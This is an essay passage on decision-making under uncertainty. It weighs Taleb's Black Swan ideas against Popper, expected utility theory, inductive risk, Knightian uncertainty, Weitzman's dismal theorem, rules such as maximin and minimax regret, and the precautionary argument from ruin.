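People often have to act before anyone has finished testing. In *Objective Knowledge*, Popper says they should not rely on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is true, but should prefer the best-tested one as a basis for action. He calls this preference rational but concedes to Hume that there are no good reasons to expect it to succeed.

The advice leaves out the size of the loss. Suppose that 100 people have eaten the unfamiliar plant unharmed. Both the theory that it is harmless to everyone and the theory that it poisons one person in 1,000 have survived. Popper gives a theory more credit for surviving tests if it ran a greater risk of failing them. The first theory ran the greater risk, since one poisoning would have refuted it, so by his standard it is better tested, and someone who acts on it eats the salad. But with the stakes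 used earlier, that person should refuse the salad if the chance of poisoning is above 1 in 10,001.

A follower of Popper could reply with an even better-tested theory, that some unfamiliar plants are poisonous. That is true and a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't settle whether a starving man should eat this particular plant.

Sometimes no theory is clearly the best tested. The statistician David Cox, in his comments on Lindley's paper, recalls an early British report on AIDS whose cover showed several quite different forecasts of the epidemic. The report's planning recommendation was based on the informal judgment that it was better to overpredict and provide too much care than to underpredict and provide too little. That judgment made it possible to choose a forecast to plan for without deciding which was most likely to be right.

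Wesley Salmon, who wrote about Reichenbach's wager, attacked Popper's advice more directly in "Rational Prediction" (1981). Popper held that a theory's degree of corroboration, his measure of how well it has stood up to tests, describes only its past performance and implies nothing about the future. Salmon accepts that this measure might help scientists choose which theory to study next, but someone who has to make a practical prediction wants to know what will happen. If the theory's test record is evidence about that, Popper has let induction back in. Otherwise, the record gives no reason to prefer the best-tested theory to any other for making the prediction.

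Two theories about bread illustrate the objection. One is that bread always nourishes, and the other is that it nourishes until midnight tonight and poisons people afterwards. Both have survived every meal so far, so past results alone are no basis for choosing which to rely on tomorrow.

David Miller, one of Popper's strictest defenders, rejects the demand for a reason. He says that being rational means criticizing proposals and dropping the ones that fail, and that someone may act on whatever survives without first showing that it is likely to succeed. Alan Musgrave, another defender, distinguishes a reason for believing a theory from a reason for the theory itself. He holds that it is reasonable to believe a theory that has withstood serious criticism, even though withstanding criticism does not make the theory true or even probable.

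Both replies are consistent, but neither is much help to someone deciding what to eat. The theory about midnight fits the same past meals, and a critic who calls it arbitrary has not shown that it is false. Musgrave can call it unreasonable to believe, but his position does not let him say that the reasonable belief is more likely to be true, which is what the person deciding wants to know. Popper admitted in his 1974 replies to his critics that there might be a "whiff" of inductivism in linking corroboration with closeness to the truth. Taleb also relies on induction, but he has less to explain because he does not claim to do without it.

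### Popper on the cost of error

Popper weighed the costs of error much more carefully when he wrote about politics. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he says that political philosophers since Plato have asked who should rule. He proposes asking instead how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. This shift is very close to Taleb's change of question and to Hume's remarks about the restraints of laws and senates.

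Popper also opposes redesigning a whole society at once. He recommends what he calls piecemeal engineering, which means reforming one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or the courts. If such a reform fails, he says, "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult". Small reforms are also better tests. A government that changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result, and its leaders have a strong motive to silence anyone who reports that the plan is failing.

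Popper adds that governments should fight the worst suffering before they try to increase happiness, and he denies that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical. Taleb's payoff asymmetry instead compares the sizes of gains and losses once someone has decided what they are worth. A government could therefore accept all of Taleb's arithmetic and still value a great deal of new happiness above the relief of a little pain, and Popper would object to that ranking.

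So Taleb was not the first to say that people should limit the damage their mistakes can do. He told Sandis that Popper's really potent contribution was his account of the limits of forecasting, which understates the contribution of *The Open Society*. Taleb adds a way to recognize when small, reversible steps are less safe than they look. Suppose a government lets a few banks lend to house buyers who have no deposit, and promises to end the scheme if borrowers default. If each year has a 5 percent chance of a housing slump, a three-year trial has an 86 percent chance of ending without one. The scheme then appears safe, and other banks copy it. When a slump comes, the government can quickly reverse the law, but the banks will not get their money back.

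Popper would be right to want a harder test, and Taleb's work on tails and curvature helps to define one. The test should cover a period long enough to include a slump, or simulate one, and estimate how fast losses would grow if every bank joined. If nobody can run such a test, Taleb would cap the amount banks may lend under the scheme.

Popper writes in *Objective Knowledge* that scientists try to let their false theories die in their stead, while a believer, whether animal or human, perishes with his false beliefs. The turkey fits his description of the believer. A physicist whose theory fails an experiment can propose another, but a bank that lends all its capital on a theory about house prices finds out that the theory is false by losing the capital, so it has to limit its lending before the theory is tested.

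## Is this old decision theory under a new name?

A student of decision theory in the 1950s could have worked out what to do about Taleb's plant and his bet. The earlier sums, about −99 for eating the plant and +1 for taking the bet, follow the rule of expected utility theory, which is to weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. These sums don't depend on fat tails, black swans or a view about induction. So the charge that Taleb gave an old theory a new name is serious, although his critics have mostly accused him of other things.

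### What the critics claim

In the extracts from *The American Statistician* that MacTutor reprints, Aaron Brown says that the book contains a lot of important material but "little that is new to the profession". He means the profession of statistics, and he credits Taleb with telling its members things they seldom hear put so dramatically. Robert Lund agrees with what he takes to be the central premise, that the extremes of a distribution often matter more than its average. He objects to Taleb's exaggeration and naivety, not to his borrowing. Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, the journal's editors, complain that Taleb met a few statisticians who ignored outliers and concluded that all of them do. They point out that this is the very kind of inference Hume warned against. (Taleb was kinder a year later. *The limits of statistics*, a blog post about his essay on the fourth quadrant, quotes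 him blaming careless users of statistics and calling professional statisticians "remarkably introspective and self-critical".)

Dennis Lindley reviewed *The Black Swan* in *Significance*, a magazine of the Royal Statistical Society. Andrew Gelman thinks Lindley judged the book by its statistical content, whereas Gelman liked it for its stories and ideas. A commenter on Gelman's post, *Dennis Lindley's and Christian Robert's reviews of The Black Swan*, had taken graduate finance classes at Chicago in the late 1970s. He says that Eugene Fama had shown in the 1960s that share prices have fatter tails than the normal distribution, and that option traders knew this long before Taleb wrote. This claim is about who discovered fat tails in markets and doesn't affect Taleb's advice on what to do about them.

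The economist Paul Davidson argues in *Black swans and Knight's epistemological uncertainty* (2010) that Taleb's idea is equivalent to one Frank Knight published in 1921 about odds that nobody can calculate.

Eric Falkenstein comes closest to making the full charge. He was running a Value at Risk project when Taleb began attacking that method in 1996, which gave him reason to be annoyed. In *Nassim Taleb's Black Swan*, Falkenstein (2009) calls the arguments about risk in Taleb's book "at least a generation old". He traces fat tails to Benoit Mandelbrot in 1962, unquantifiable risk to Knight, and people's mistakes about probability to a 1982 collection edited by Daniel Kahneman, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky. But these predecessors explain why people misjudge rare events, and Falkenstein does not make the more damaging half of the charge, that Taleb's advice about how to act is expected utility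 theory.

Falkenstein does reason like an expected utility theorist when he asks what protection costs. He cites two studies, by Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway and by Oleg Bondarenko, which found that people who sold put options, a form of insurance against falling prices, made unusually high profits. Taleb answered that the crash of 1987 alone would have repaid a buyer for decades of losses, but according to Falkenstein, Bondarenko included 1987 and got the same result. In May 2006, when General Motors was in trouble and its shares cost about $32, the price of options that paid only below $15 implied more than twice the volatility that ordinary options on the same shares did. The sellers had already thought of a collapse and charged for it. This is good evidence against buying such options to get rich, but weaker evidence against buying them to avoid ruin, since fire insurance also loses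 money for its buyers on average.

### Older ways of weighing harm

The *Port-Royal Logic* (1662), a textbook by the French theologians Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, says that people deciding how to avoid a harm should consider its probability as well as its size, and the proportion between them. It argues that people who are terrified of thunder because they might die should remember that lightning kills perhaps one person in two million. They consider only how bad the outcome could be, which is the opposite of the turkey's mistake of considering only how often things had gone well. Anyone who took literally Taleb's remark that consequences are "everything" would make the same mistake as the people who fear thunder.

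Blaise Pascal, who was close to the same religious circle, applied this reasoning to an infinite reward in notes that his friends published in 1670, after his death. A person who lives as a believer gives up some finite pleasures but gains an infinite reward if God exists. Any chance above zero, multiplied by infinity, outweighs what he gives up, so he does not need to know how likely it is that God exists.

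Taleb discusses Pascal's wager in his thirteenth chapter. He thinks it is poor theology, because it assumes that God would not punish a false belief, but he applies the reasoning elsewhere. He says it removes the need to understand the probabilities of rare events, since we can look at the payoff instead. But that is true only when the payoff is infinite. If heaven were worth a million times the sacrifice, the wager would be worth making only if the chance that God exists were above about one in a million, and a doubter would have to judge whether it was. The loss from a market crash is finite, so an investor who uses Pascal's argument still needs a rough probability of a crash.

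The pattern is older than Pascal. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, finds it in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates admits there that he may not have proved that inquiry leads to knowledge, but says people will be better and braver if they look for it. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of the search, searching is worthwhile even when the chance of success is 1 in 1,000.

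In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli added the idea that the same sum of money matters less to a rich man than to a poor one. In one of his examples, a merchant in St Petersburg is waiting for a cargo from Amsterdam worth 10,000 roubles. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, so the average loss is 500 roubles, but the insurers charge 800. On Bernoulli's assumption about the value of money, the merchant should pay if the rest of his fortune is below 5,043 roubles. The insurance seller can use the same method to decide when to buy a cap at more than a fair price. Bernoulli also considers a merchant who has 4,000 ducats at home and must bring 8,000 ducats' worth of goods across a sea where one ship in ten sinks. Dividing the goods between two ships raises their value to him from 6,751 ducats to 7,033. Taleb gave the same advice in 2012, when he recommended breaking the stone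 into pebbles.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson brought the consequences of mistakes into statistical testing. In a 1933 paper, they distinguish between the error of rejecting a true hypothesis and that of accepting a false one. They compare a test to a trial. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on the consequences, such as whether the punishment is a fine or death. They say that mathematics can show how to control each kind of error, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

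The statistician Abraham Wald then assigned a numerical loss to every wrong decision and compared rules for deciding by the average loss each would cause. Suppose the loss is 1 for discarding a safe batch of vaccine and 1,000 for releasing a contaminated one. A test fails 10 percent of safe batches and passes 5 percent of contaminated ones.

| Rule | Average loss if the batch is safe | Average loss if it is contaminated |
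|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 0 | 1,000 |
| Release only if it passes | 0.1 | 50 |
| Discard without testing | 1 | 0 |

Each rule is best for some batches. The manufacturer should use the test if the chance of contamination is between about 1 in 9,500 and 1 in 57, a range so wide that a rough guess is often enough. (Wald also had a rule for choosing without a probability, which uses only the worst figure in each row.) Physicians have used the same reasoning since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for the break-even probability of disease, above which a doctor should treat.

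Leonard Savage completed the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He starts from a person's choices and asks what would make them consistent. One of his conditions is that someone who prefers to sell insurance both when he assumes a crash and when he assumes no crash should also prefer to sell it when he does not know which will happen. Savage proves that anyone whose choices meet all his conditions acts as if he assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and always chose the action with the highest expected utility. His proof does not require the probabilities to match how often the events actually happen.

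### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers of science also argued about the consequences of error half a century before *The Black Swan*. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be will "depend on how serious a mistake would be". We should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison, but we can be much less sure when accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical judgments in the course of doing science, because deciding how bad a mistake would be is an ethical judgment.

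Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner separates his argument from weaker ones. Everyone agreed that scientists use values when they choose what to study and that personal bias affects their work, but one could say that the choice comes before science starts and that bias is a failure to do science properly. Deciding that the evidence is strong enough is different, because nobody can accept a hypothesis without doing so. Statisticians who use the 5 percent level have made this decision too, and Rudner quotes a textbook's admission that there is "nothing sacred" about that figure. He would have liked to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously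 asked themselves that question.

He says that C. West Churchman, Russell Ackoff and Wald put forward much of the argument before him.

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey grants that anyone who accepts hypotheses must weigh how serious a mistake would be, but he concludes from this that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He argues that they should work out how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

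Jeffrey considers the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. How bad a mistake would be depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, which the hypothesis does not specify. The same evidence could be good enough for the monkeys and not for the children. The problem is greater for a law of nature, because people may use it in thousands of decisions with different stakes, and a scientist cannot pick one level of evidence that suits them all. Jeffrey quotes the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who says that we choose actions and do not, strictly speaking, accept hypotheses.

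The children and the monkeys differ in the same way as the turkey and the neighbour who watched over the fence. In each pair, the evidence is the same but the exposure differs. Jeffrey had therefore already drawn the distinction that Taleb's change of question depends on, and more clearly than Taleb did.

Rudner anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who says a hypothesis has probability *p* has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*. She must have decided that her evidence for this was good enough, and that decision again requires an ethical judgment. A Bayesian would answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it, just as someone can feel cold without concluding that he does.

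That answer works for a private opinion but less well for a published number. The insurance seller got three different crash probabilities from three supposedly neutral starting assumptions, and only one was low enough for him to keep selling. A statistician who reports one of the three has in effect made his decision for him, whether or not she considered what he could lose. She could report all three, and usually should, but she would still have chosen which assumptions to include.

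Heather Douglas, an American philosopher, revived Rudner's argument in 2000 with a case from research on dioxin's cancer risk. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours leads to more false alarms, while counting them as healthy leads to more missed cancers. These decisions shape the data even before anyone calculates a probability. In her 2009 book, Douglas says that scientists should weigh the ethical and social consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly", as *Inductive Risk* quotes her. She adds that the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but can never count as evidence. A pathologist may demand more proof that dioxin is safe because cancer is terrible, but may not treat that as a reason to believe dioxin causes it.

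Jeffrey is right that the person who bears the loss should usually make the decision, and Rudner is right that the numbers this person receives depend on other people's decisions. Taleb could use both points, but he also advises limiting the harm a wrong decision can do. An official who follows Rudner asks for more tests before approving a dangerous drug. If he follows Taleb, he may also let only 200 patients have it in the first year. This would make him no surer that the drug is safe, but fewer people would be harmed if it isn't.

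### Can a probability be missing?

Taleb's best defence is that expected utility requires probabilities, and we do not have them for rare events. The calculation for the plant needed the figure of 1 percent, so we cannot do it if nobody can supply that figure.

This complaint is also old. Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but if he knows what proportion usually do, he can treat the breakages as a cost like any other. Someone who founds a new kind of business has no such record, and Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing that uncertainty. John Maynard Keynes, who published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year, argued that many probabilities have no numerical value. In 1937 he gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in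 twenty years' time. Jeffrey reported in 1956 that the most influential school of statisticians of the day thought that in many cases no assignment of numbers to hypotheses could be justified.

Bayesians reply that the probabilities are never missing, because we can infer them from the bets a person will accept. They could offer the insurance seller a choice between two tickets. One pays $1,000 if the market crashes tomorrow, and the other pays $1,000 if a ball drawn from a barrel of 10,000 is red. They would then change the number of red balls until he doesn't care which ticket he gets. If he stops caring at two red balls, his probability of a crash is 2 in 10,000. The method works for events that have never happened, and bookmakers do something like it. Falkenstein says London bookmakers offered 250 to 1 against the discovery of a perpetual motion machine and 100 to 1 against contact with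 aliens.

The seller, though, should sell if his number is one red ball and stop if it is three. Few people have preferences precise enough to distinguish the two. Jeffrey, who relies on betting odds himself, says they are like a mercury thermometer, accurate only within a certain range. He says the usual way to make them reliable is to keep the stakes small compared with the bettor's fortune but not so small that they bore him. That is hard at odds of 5,000 to 1, because a stake of one dollar means a prize of $5,000, a large sum to most people, and a prize of $50 means a stake of one cent.

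A Bayesian may say that the seller's choices reveal a probability, however hard he finds the tickets. If he sells insurance at 1 a day and cares only about his average profit, he is acting as if the chance of a crash were below 1 in 5,001. That is true, but he wanted the probability to help him decide whether to sell. Savage's theorem guarantees that consistent choices imply some probability, but it gives him no reason to think that his is any good.

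Taleb has a stronger point about events that people have not thought of. The economist John Kay, in his *Book Review* of *The Black Swan*, says that an event can have a probability only if someone can describe it. Nobody could have estimated the chance that someone would invent the wheel, because describing the wheel would have meant inventing it.

*Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) defines a black swan as something that could really happen but is not among the outcomes a person has thought of and believes possible. Either she never thought of it, or she thought of it and wrongly dismissed it. The bird itself is an example of the second case, because Europeans had imagined black swans since the time of the Roman poet Juvenal and used them as a byword for something impossible.

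They give the example of a roulette player who knows only the European wheel, which has 37 pockets numbered 0 to 36. An American wheel has one more, marked 00. If he plays on one without looking closely, 00 is an outcome he never thought of.

This counts against Davidson's claim that black swans are just Knight's uncertainty, at least if that term means known outcomes with unknown odds. Faulkner and colleagues say that discussions of uncertainty in economics have mostly concerned outcomes that people can imagine and state. They also note that some writers on business use Knight's name for ignorance of the outcomes themselves, so the disagreement is partly about what "Knightian" means. Davidson's contrast between Taleb and Keynes is more convincing. He reads Taleb as locating uncertainty in what people know and Keynes as locating it in the world, which fits Taleb's own contrast between the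 turkey and the butcher.

Suppose someone offers the roulette player 1 a spin for a promise to pay 10,000 if the ball ever lands in a pocket other than 0 to 36. He thinks this is free money and accepts. The ball lands on 00 once in 38 spins, so he loses about 262 a spin on average. His choices meet all of Savage's conditions, and they imply that the event that will ruin him has a probability of zero. Better arithmetic would not help him, but he might save himself by following Taleb's advice to rank his commitments by the harm they could do. The 10,000 is written in the contract, and he could ask why anyone would pay him for a promise if he could never have to pay out.

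The advice helps here because the contract states the loss. Without a stated loss, there is nothing to rank. In *Monochrome swans*, the Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2014), suggests a way to prepare even then. He says that people can often tell which hazards they understand poorly without foreseeing exactly what will go wrong, and that it seems reasonable to avoid those hazards because nobody can put a limit on the loss beforehand. His argument gives a reason for the precautionary principle, which is also older than Taleb's book, but it gives no guidance when every available choice is poorly understood.

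### When the expected loss has no limit

Expected utility can fail to give a usable answer even when a person has all the probabilities. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed this in a 2009 article on climate change and called the result the dismal theorem.

He asks how much people today should give up to have one more unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to people who are poor. On a common assumption, its value quadruples each time everybody's consumption halves. If the logarithm of future consumption followed a normal distribution and economists knew how widely it might vary, repeated halvings would become rare fast enough to keep the average value of an extra unit finite. But economists have to estimate the variation from limited data, and allowing for this uncertainty turns the normal distribution into one with fat tails. The probability of each further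 halving then falls much more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises, so the average has no limit. The theory therefore implies that people should give up almost everything they have for a little more protection.

An example with invented probabilities shows what goes wrong. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster that halves the world's consumption at least once, and that the chance of exactly *k* halvings is proportional to 1/*k*⁴. The table gives the disaster's contribution to the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, where an extra unit today is worth 1.

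| Worst case included | Contribution of the disaster |
|---|---|
| 5 halvings (1/32 of today's consumption) | 0.08 |
| 10 halvings (about 1/1,000) | 1.7 |
| 20 halvings (about one millionth) | 92,000 |

People have a modest reason to prepare for the disaster in the first row, and a reason to do nothing else in the last. The rows differ only in how low the calculation lets consumption fall, and nobody could survive on a thousandth of today's consumption anyway.

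William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the best-known models of the economics of climate change, replied that the result depends on special assumptions. The tails must be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either assumption fails, the average is finite. He added that anyone who accepted the theorem would have to pay almost any price to remove even a minute chance that civilization will end, for instance from an asteroid, and people do not behave that way. Societies can also learn that the climate is changing faster than expected and change their policies before the worst happens.

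Weitzman knew that the infinite expected loss should not be taken literally. He suggested a limit based on how much people value avoiding death, and stressed that the answer would depend heavily on where it was set. Nordhaus is right that the expected loss need not be infinite, but the data give little guidance on where to set the limit that makes it finite, as Weitzman argued.

The theorem only partly supports Taleb. It supports his view that a calculation can be useless when it rests on the far end of a fat tail. But Weitzman found it with the ordinary tools of expected utility, and he reasons as a Bayesian with a probability for every level of consumption, so his problem does not come from missing probabilities. Nor does an infinite expected loss support caution in general. If cutting emissions quickly also carries some tiny chance of a collapse with fat tails, both policies have an infinite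 expected loss, and the theory cannot rank them. Pascal's wager has the same weakness, since there might be a god who rewards only doubters.

### What is old and what may be new

Most of what Taleb says about acting on uncertain beliefs has a clear predecessor.

| Taleb's idea | Earlier version | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the size of a harm as well as its chance | *Port-Royal Logic*, 1662 | Old |
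| Pay extra to avoid ruin, and split large exposures | Bernoulli, 1738 | Old |
| Ask for more evidence when a mistake would cost more | Neyman and Pearson, Wald, Rudner | Old |
| One belief can be safe for one person and dangerous for another | Jeffrey, 1956 | Old |
| Some probabilities have no reliable value | Knight and Keynes, 1921 | Old |
| Market prices have fat tails | Mandelbrot, 1962 | Old |
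| Change the exposure before improving the forecast | Bernoulli's merchants | New emphasis |
| Look for large losses whose cause nobody has listed | Engineers' safety margins | New emphasis |
| Use the type of payoff and the type of tail to decide whether to trust statistics | Known separately | May be new |
| Test for fragility by comparing three outcomes | Jensen's inequality, 1906 | Old mathematics, perhaps a new use |

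The new emphasis has practical value because expected utility theory ranks only the actions someone has already listed. If the insurance seller compares selling with not selling, he can use the theory to choose between them, but not to come up with the idea of a cap. Once he adds the cap, the theory can be used to evaluate it, as it was for the merchant in St Petersburg. Taleb's habit of asking first how to lose less helps people find more options to compare.

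The strongest candidate for a new idea is the table of four quadrants. Statisticians already knew about fat tails and gamblers about yes-or-no bets, but Taleb combined the two into a check that a banker can make before he calculates anything. If his payoff depends on the size of an event and the tails may be fat, he should distrust his expected loss, even if he calculated it with impeccable Bayesian methods. None of the predecessors in the table offers that check in such a simple form, and Wald's and Savage's theories would let him go straight to the calculation.

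The test that Taleb and Raphael Douady propose for banks is harder to classify as old or new. The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906 that when a curve bends downwards, the average of its values is below its value at the average. Option traders have long measured the curvature of their positions for this reason. Taleb and Douady apply the measurement to traffic, public deficits and stress tests, where people often supply a single forecast and never ask what happens on either side of it. The mathematics is old, but a regulator who asks a bank for three numbers, one at the forecast and one on each side, may find a loss that the bank's own expected utility calculation left out.

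## What should one do with known stakes and no probabilities?

A banker who distrusts his estimate of expected loss still has to decide whether to make the loan. Taleb would tell him to look at the consequences. This advice is not yet a decision rule, because there are several ways to choose by consequences, and they lead to different decisions even when the stakes are known exactly.

Suppose a customer offers a builder a job that requires a new material. If the material lasts, the builder earns 1,000. If it fails, he loses 10,000. He can buy insurance for 200 that limits his total loss to 500, and he can also turn the job down. Nobody can tell him how likely the material is to fail. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty, which means there is no available probability or no agreed model that would give one.

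| | The material lasts | The material fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay exposed** | +1,000 | −10,000 |
| **Cap the loss** | +800 | −500 |
| **Abstain** | 0 | 0 |

The figures measure what each result is worth to him, so he can average them if he finds a probability. No row dominates the others, so he needs a rule to choose among them.

### Four rules and three answers

Wald's maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes of the builder's options are −10,000, −500 and, for abstaining, 0, so a builder who follows the rule abstains.

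Leonard Savage described another rule, minimax regret, in 1951. Under this rule, the builder chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what he gets and the most he could have got in the same circumstances. If the material lasts, the best result is +1,000, so his regret is 0 for staying exposed, 200 for capping and 1,000 for abstaining. If it fails, the best result is 0, and the regrets, in the same order, are 10,000, 500 and 0. The largest regrets are therefore 10,000, 500 and 1,000, so he buys the cap.

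Sometimes a person has a rough idea of the probability but no single figure. He can then use maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from a set of axioms in 1989. He considers every probability he thinks possible and judges each action by its lowest expected value. If *p* is the chance of failure, staying exposed is worth

1,000(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* = 1,000 − 11,000*p*,

and capping is worth

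800(1 − *p*) − 500*p* = 800 − 1,300*p*.

Suppose the builder puts *p* somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent. Staying exposed and capping are both worth least at 10 percent, where staying exposed is worth −100 and capping is worth +670. Abstaining is worth 0 whatever *p* is, so capping has the best worst case and he buys the cap.

If he settled on a chance of exactly 1 percent, staying exposed would be worth 1,000 − 110 = 890 and capping would be worth 800 − 13 = 787, so he would take the job without insurance.

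| | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Lowest expected value, *p* from 0.1% to 10% | Expected value, *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay exposed** | −10,000 | 10,000 | −100 | **+890** |
| **Cap the loss** | −500 | **500** | **+670** | +787 |
| **Abstain** | **0** | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The stakes alone do not determine which action is best, because each of the three is best under at least one rule. Maximin and minimax regret can be applied without probabilities, but anyone who uses them adds an attitude to bad outcomes or missed opportunities that is not in the table. Taleb's habit of cutting off the most extreme losses would lead the builder to choose the cap. By expected value, the cap is best only if the chance of failure is between about 2.1 and 61.5 percent.

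Under minimax regret, the builder's choice can also change when he gains an option he would reject. Suppose a bookmaker offers him a bet that loses 2,000 if the material lasts and wins 2,000 if it fails. The best result if the material fails is now +2,000, so the largest regret from capping rises from 500 to 2,500, and the largest regret from abstaining rises from 1,000 to 2,000. The bet's own largest regret is 3,000. Abstaining now has the smallest maximum regret, so the builder turns the job down, although he would cap if the bet were withdrawn. This violates the condition that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options are removed, which Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, describes as perhaps the most central consistency condition in the theory of choice.

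### A range instead of a number

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can explain a common preference that expected utility cannot. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns and wins $100 if it matches. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they name. Nobody who assigns a single probability to each colour has reason to do this, since at least one colour must have a chance of 50 percent or more in the second urn. A player who follows the rule and allows for every possible mixture compares the lowest expected value of each bet, which is $50 for the first urn and $0 for the second, whichever colour is named.

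One of the axioms expresses this dislike of the unknown. If a player is indifferent between betting on red and on black in the second urn, he should be at least as happy to let a fair coin pick the colour. Whatever the urn contains, the coin gives him an even chance of winning. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy all their axioms acts as if he had a set of probabilities and judged each action by whichever of them is least favourable to it.

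This rule becomes maximin, which judges each action by its worst outcome, if the builder allows every probability from 0 to 100 percent, and it becomes expected value maximization if he allows only one. In between, only the upper end of his range affects his choice. He stays exposed if that end is below about 2.1 percent, and he buys the cap if it is between there and 61.5 percent.

He might base the upper end of his range on experience. If other builders have used the material on 100 jobs without a failure, the rule of three puts the chance of failure below 3 percent, and he buys the cap. After 300 such jobs, the limit is 1 percent, and he stays exposed. But the theorem does not require the range to be well founded, just as Savage's theorem does not require a probability to be well founded, so a builder who picks 10 percent because it sounds cautious also satisfies the axioms.

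### The argument from ruin

The builder could lose 10,000 and start again, whereas ruin is a loss after which no further gains are possible. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that people should not weigh ruin against benefits at all.

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before science has established that it will happen. It has many versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In their version, Taleb and colleagues place the burden of proof on whoever proposes an action that might severely harm the public, and they say nobody should take the action without near-certainty that it is safe.

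Their main reason is that small risks of ruin accumulate. The chances of surviving each year multiply together, as the chances of each quiet day did for the insurance seller. With an independent 1 percent chance of ruin every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. It falls to one half after 69 years and below 1 percent after 500. With the risk of 1 in 10,000 that Taleb and colleagues use, the chance of survival falls more slowly, but it still reaches about 37 percent after 10,000 exposures.

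If 100 firms each take a 1 percent risk of ruin for one year, one of them fails on average and the others keep their profits. A single firm that takes the same risk every year for 100 years has a 63 percent chance of losing everything, including its profits from the good years. Its directors may accept the risk each year because 1 percent is small, without ever considering the risk over the whole century. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

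Taleb and colleagues restrict the precautionary principle to harm that is irreversible and systemic, meaning that it spreads through the whole system. The arithmetic behind it also holds only if people keep taking the risk. The principle does not apply to crossing the road, because a pedestrian may die but his death does not spread to everyone else. A nuclear accident can devastate a region, but they think that a small number of reactors calls for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the harm would remain local. They exempt vaccines for a similar reason. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because these can cross with wild plants and nobody could then remove the new genes.

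The crops are a weak example. Their genes may spread irreversibly, but that is far from ruin, and the paper does not explain how the spread would destroy the world's food supply. Potatoes and tomatoes also spread permanently from the Americas to other continents. Taleb and colleagues reply that farmers had developed these crops slowly and locally, and that harmful varieties would have died out. This is a reason to think the older crops are less risky, but it doesn't show that the new ones could cause ruin.

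### Where the argument is weak

The chance of survival goes to zero only if the yearly risk does not fall fast enough. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a twentieth each year as people learn to manage it. The yearly risks then add up to only 20 percent, and the chance of surviving forever is about 82 percent. Slower progress can help almost as much in practice. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year, half a percent in the second, a third of a percent in the third and so on, ruin is certain eventually, but the chance of surviving a million years is still about 87 percent. The risk could also rise, and nobody should assume that it will fall by itself. Some risks end. A project that carries a 1 percent yearly risk for ten years and then stops leaves a 90 percent chance of survival. That is low enough to reject most projects, but ruin is far from inevitable.

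Taleb and colleagues have another argument that applies even to a risk people take once. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But smaller losses can last forever too. If a library burns with the only copy of a poem, the poem is lost forever, so by this measure the harm is also infinite. They mean the argument for the complete destruction of a system or an irreplaceable part of one, but the poem is irreplaceable as well. They would do better to give extinction a very large finite harm, although they would then need a rough probability, as a doubter does if heaven is worth only a finite amount.

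A finite value would also let them compare two policies that both carry a risk of ruin. Suppose there is a natural risk of 1 in 1,000 a year that an asteroid will destroy civilization (the true figure is far lower). Engineers can build a defence that halves this risk, but testing it adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin in each of the first ten years. Without the defence, the chance of surviving a century is 90.5 percent. If the defence starts working after the ten years of tests, the chance is about 94.6 percent. A government that rejected the defence because testing adds a risk of ruin would therefore make ruin more likely over the century.

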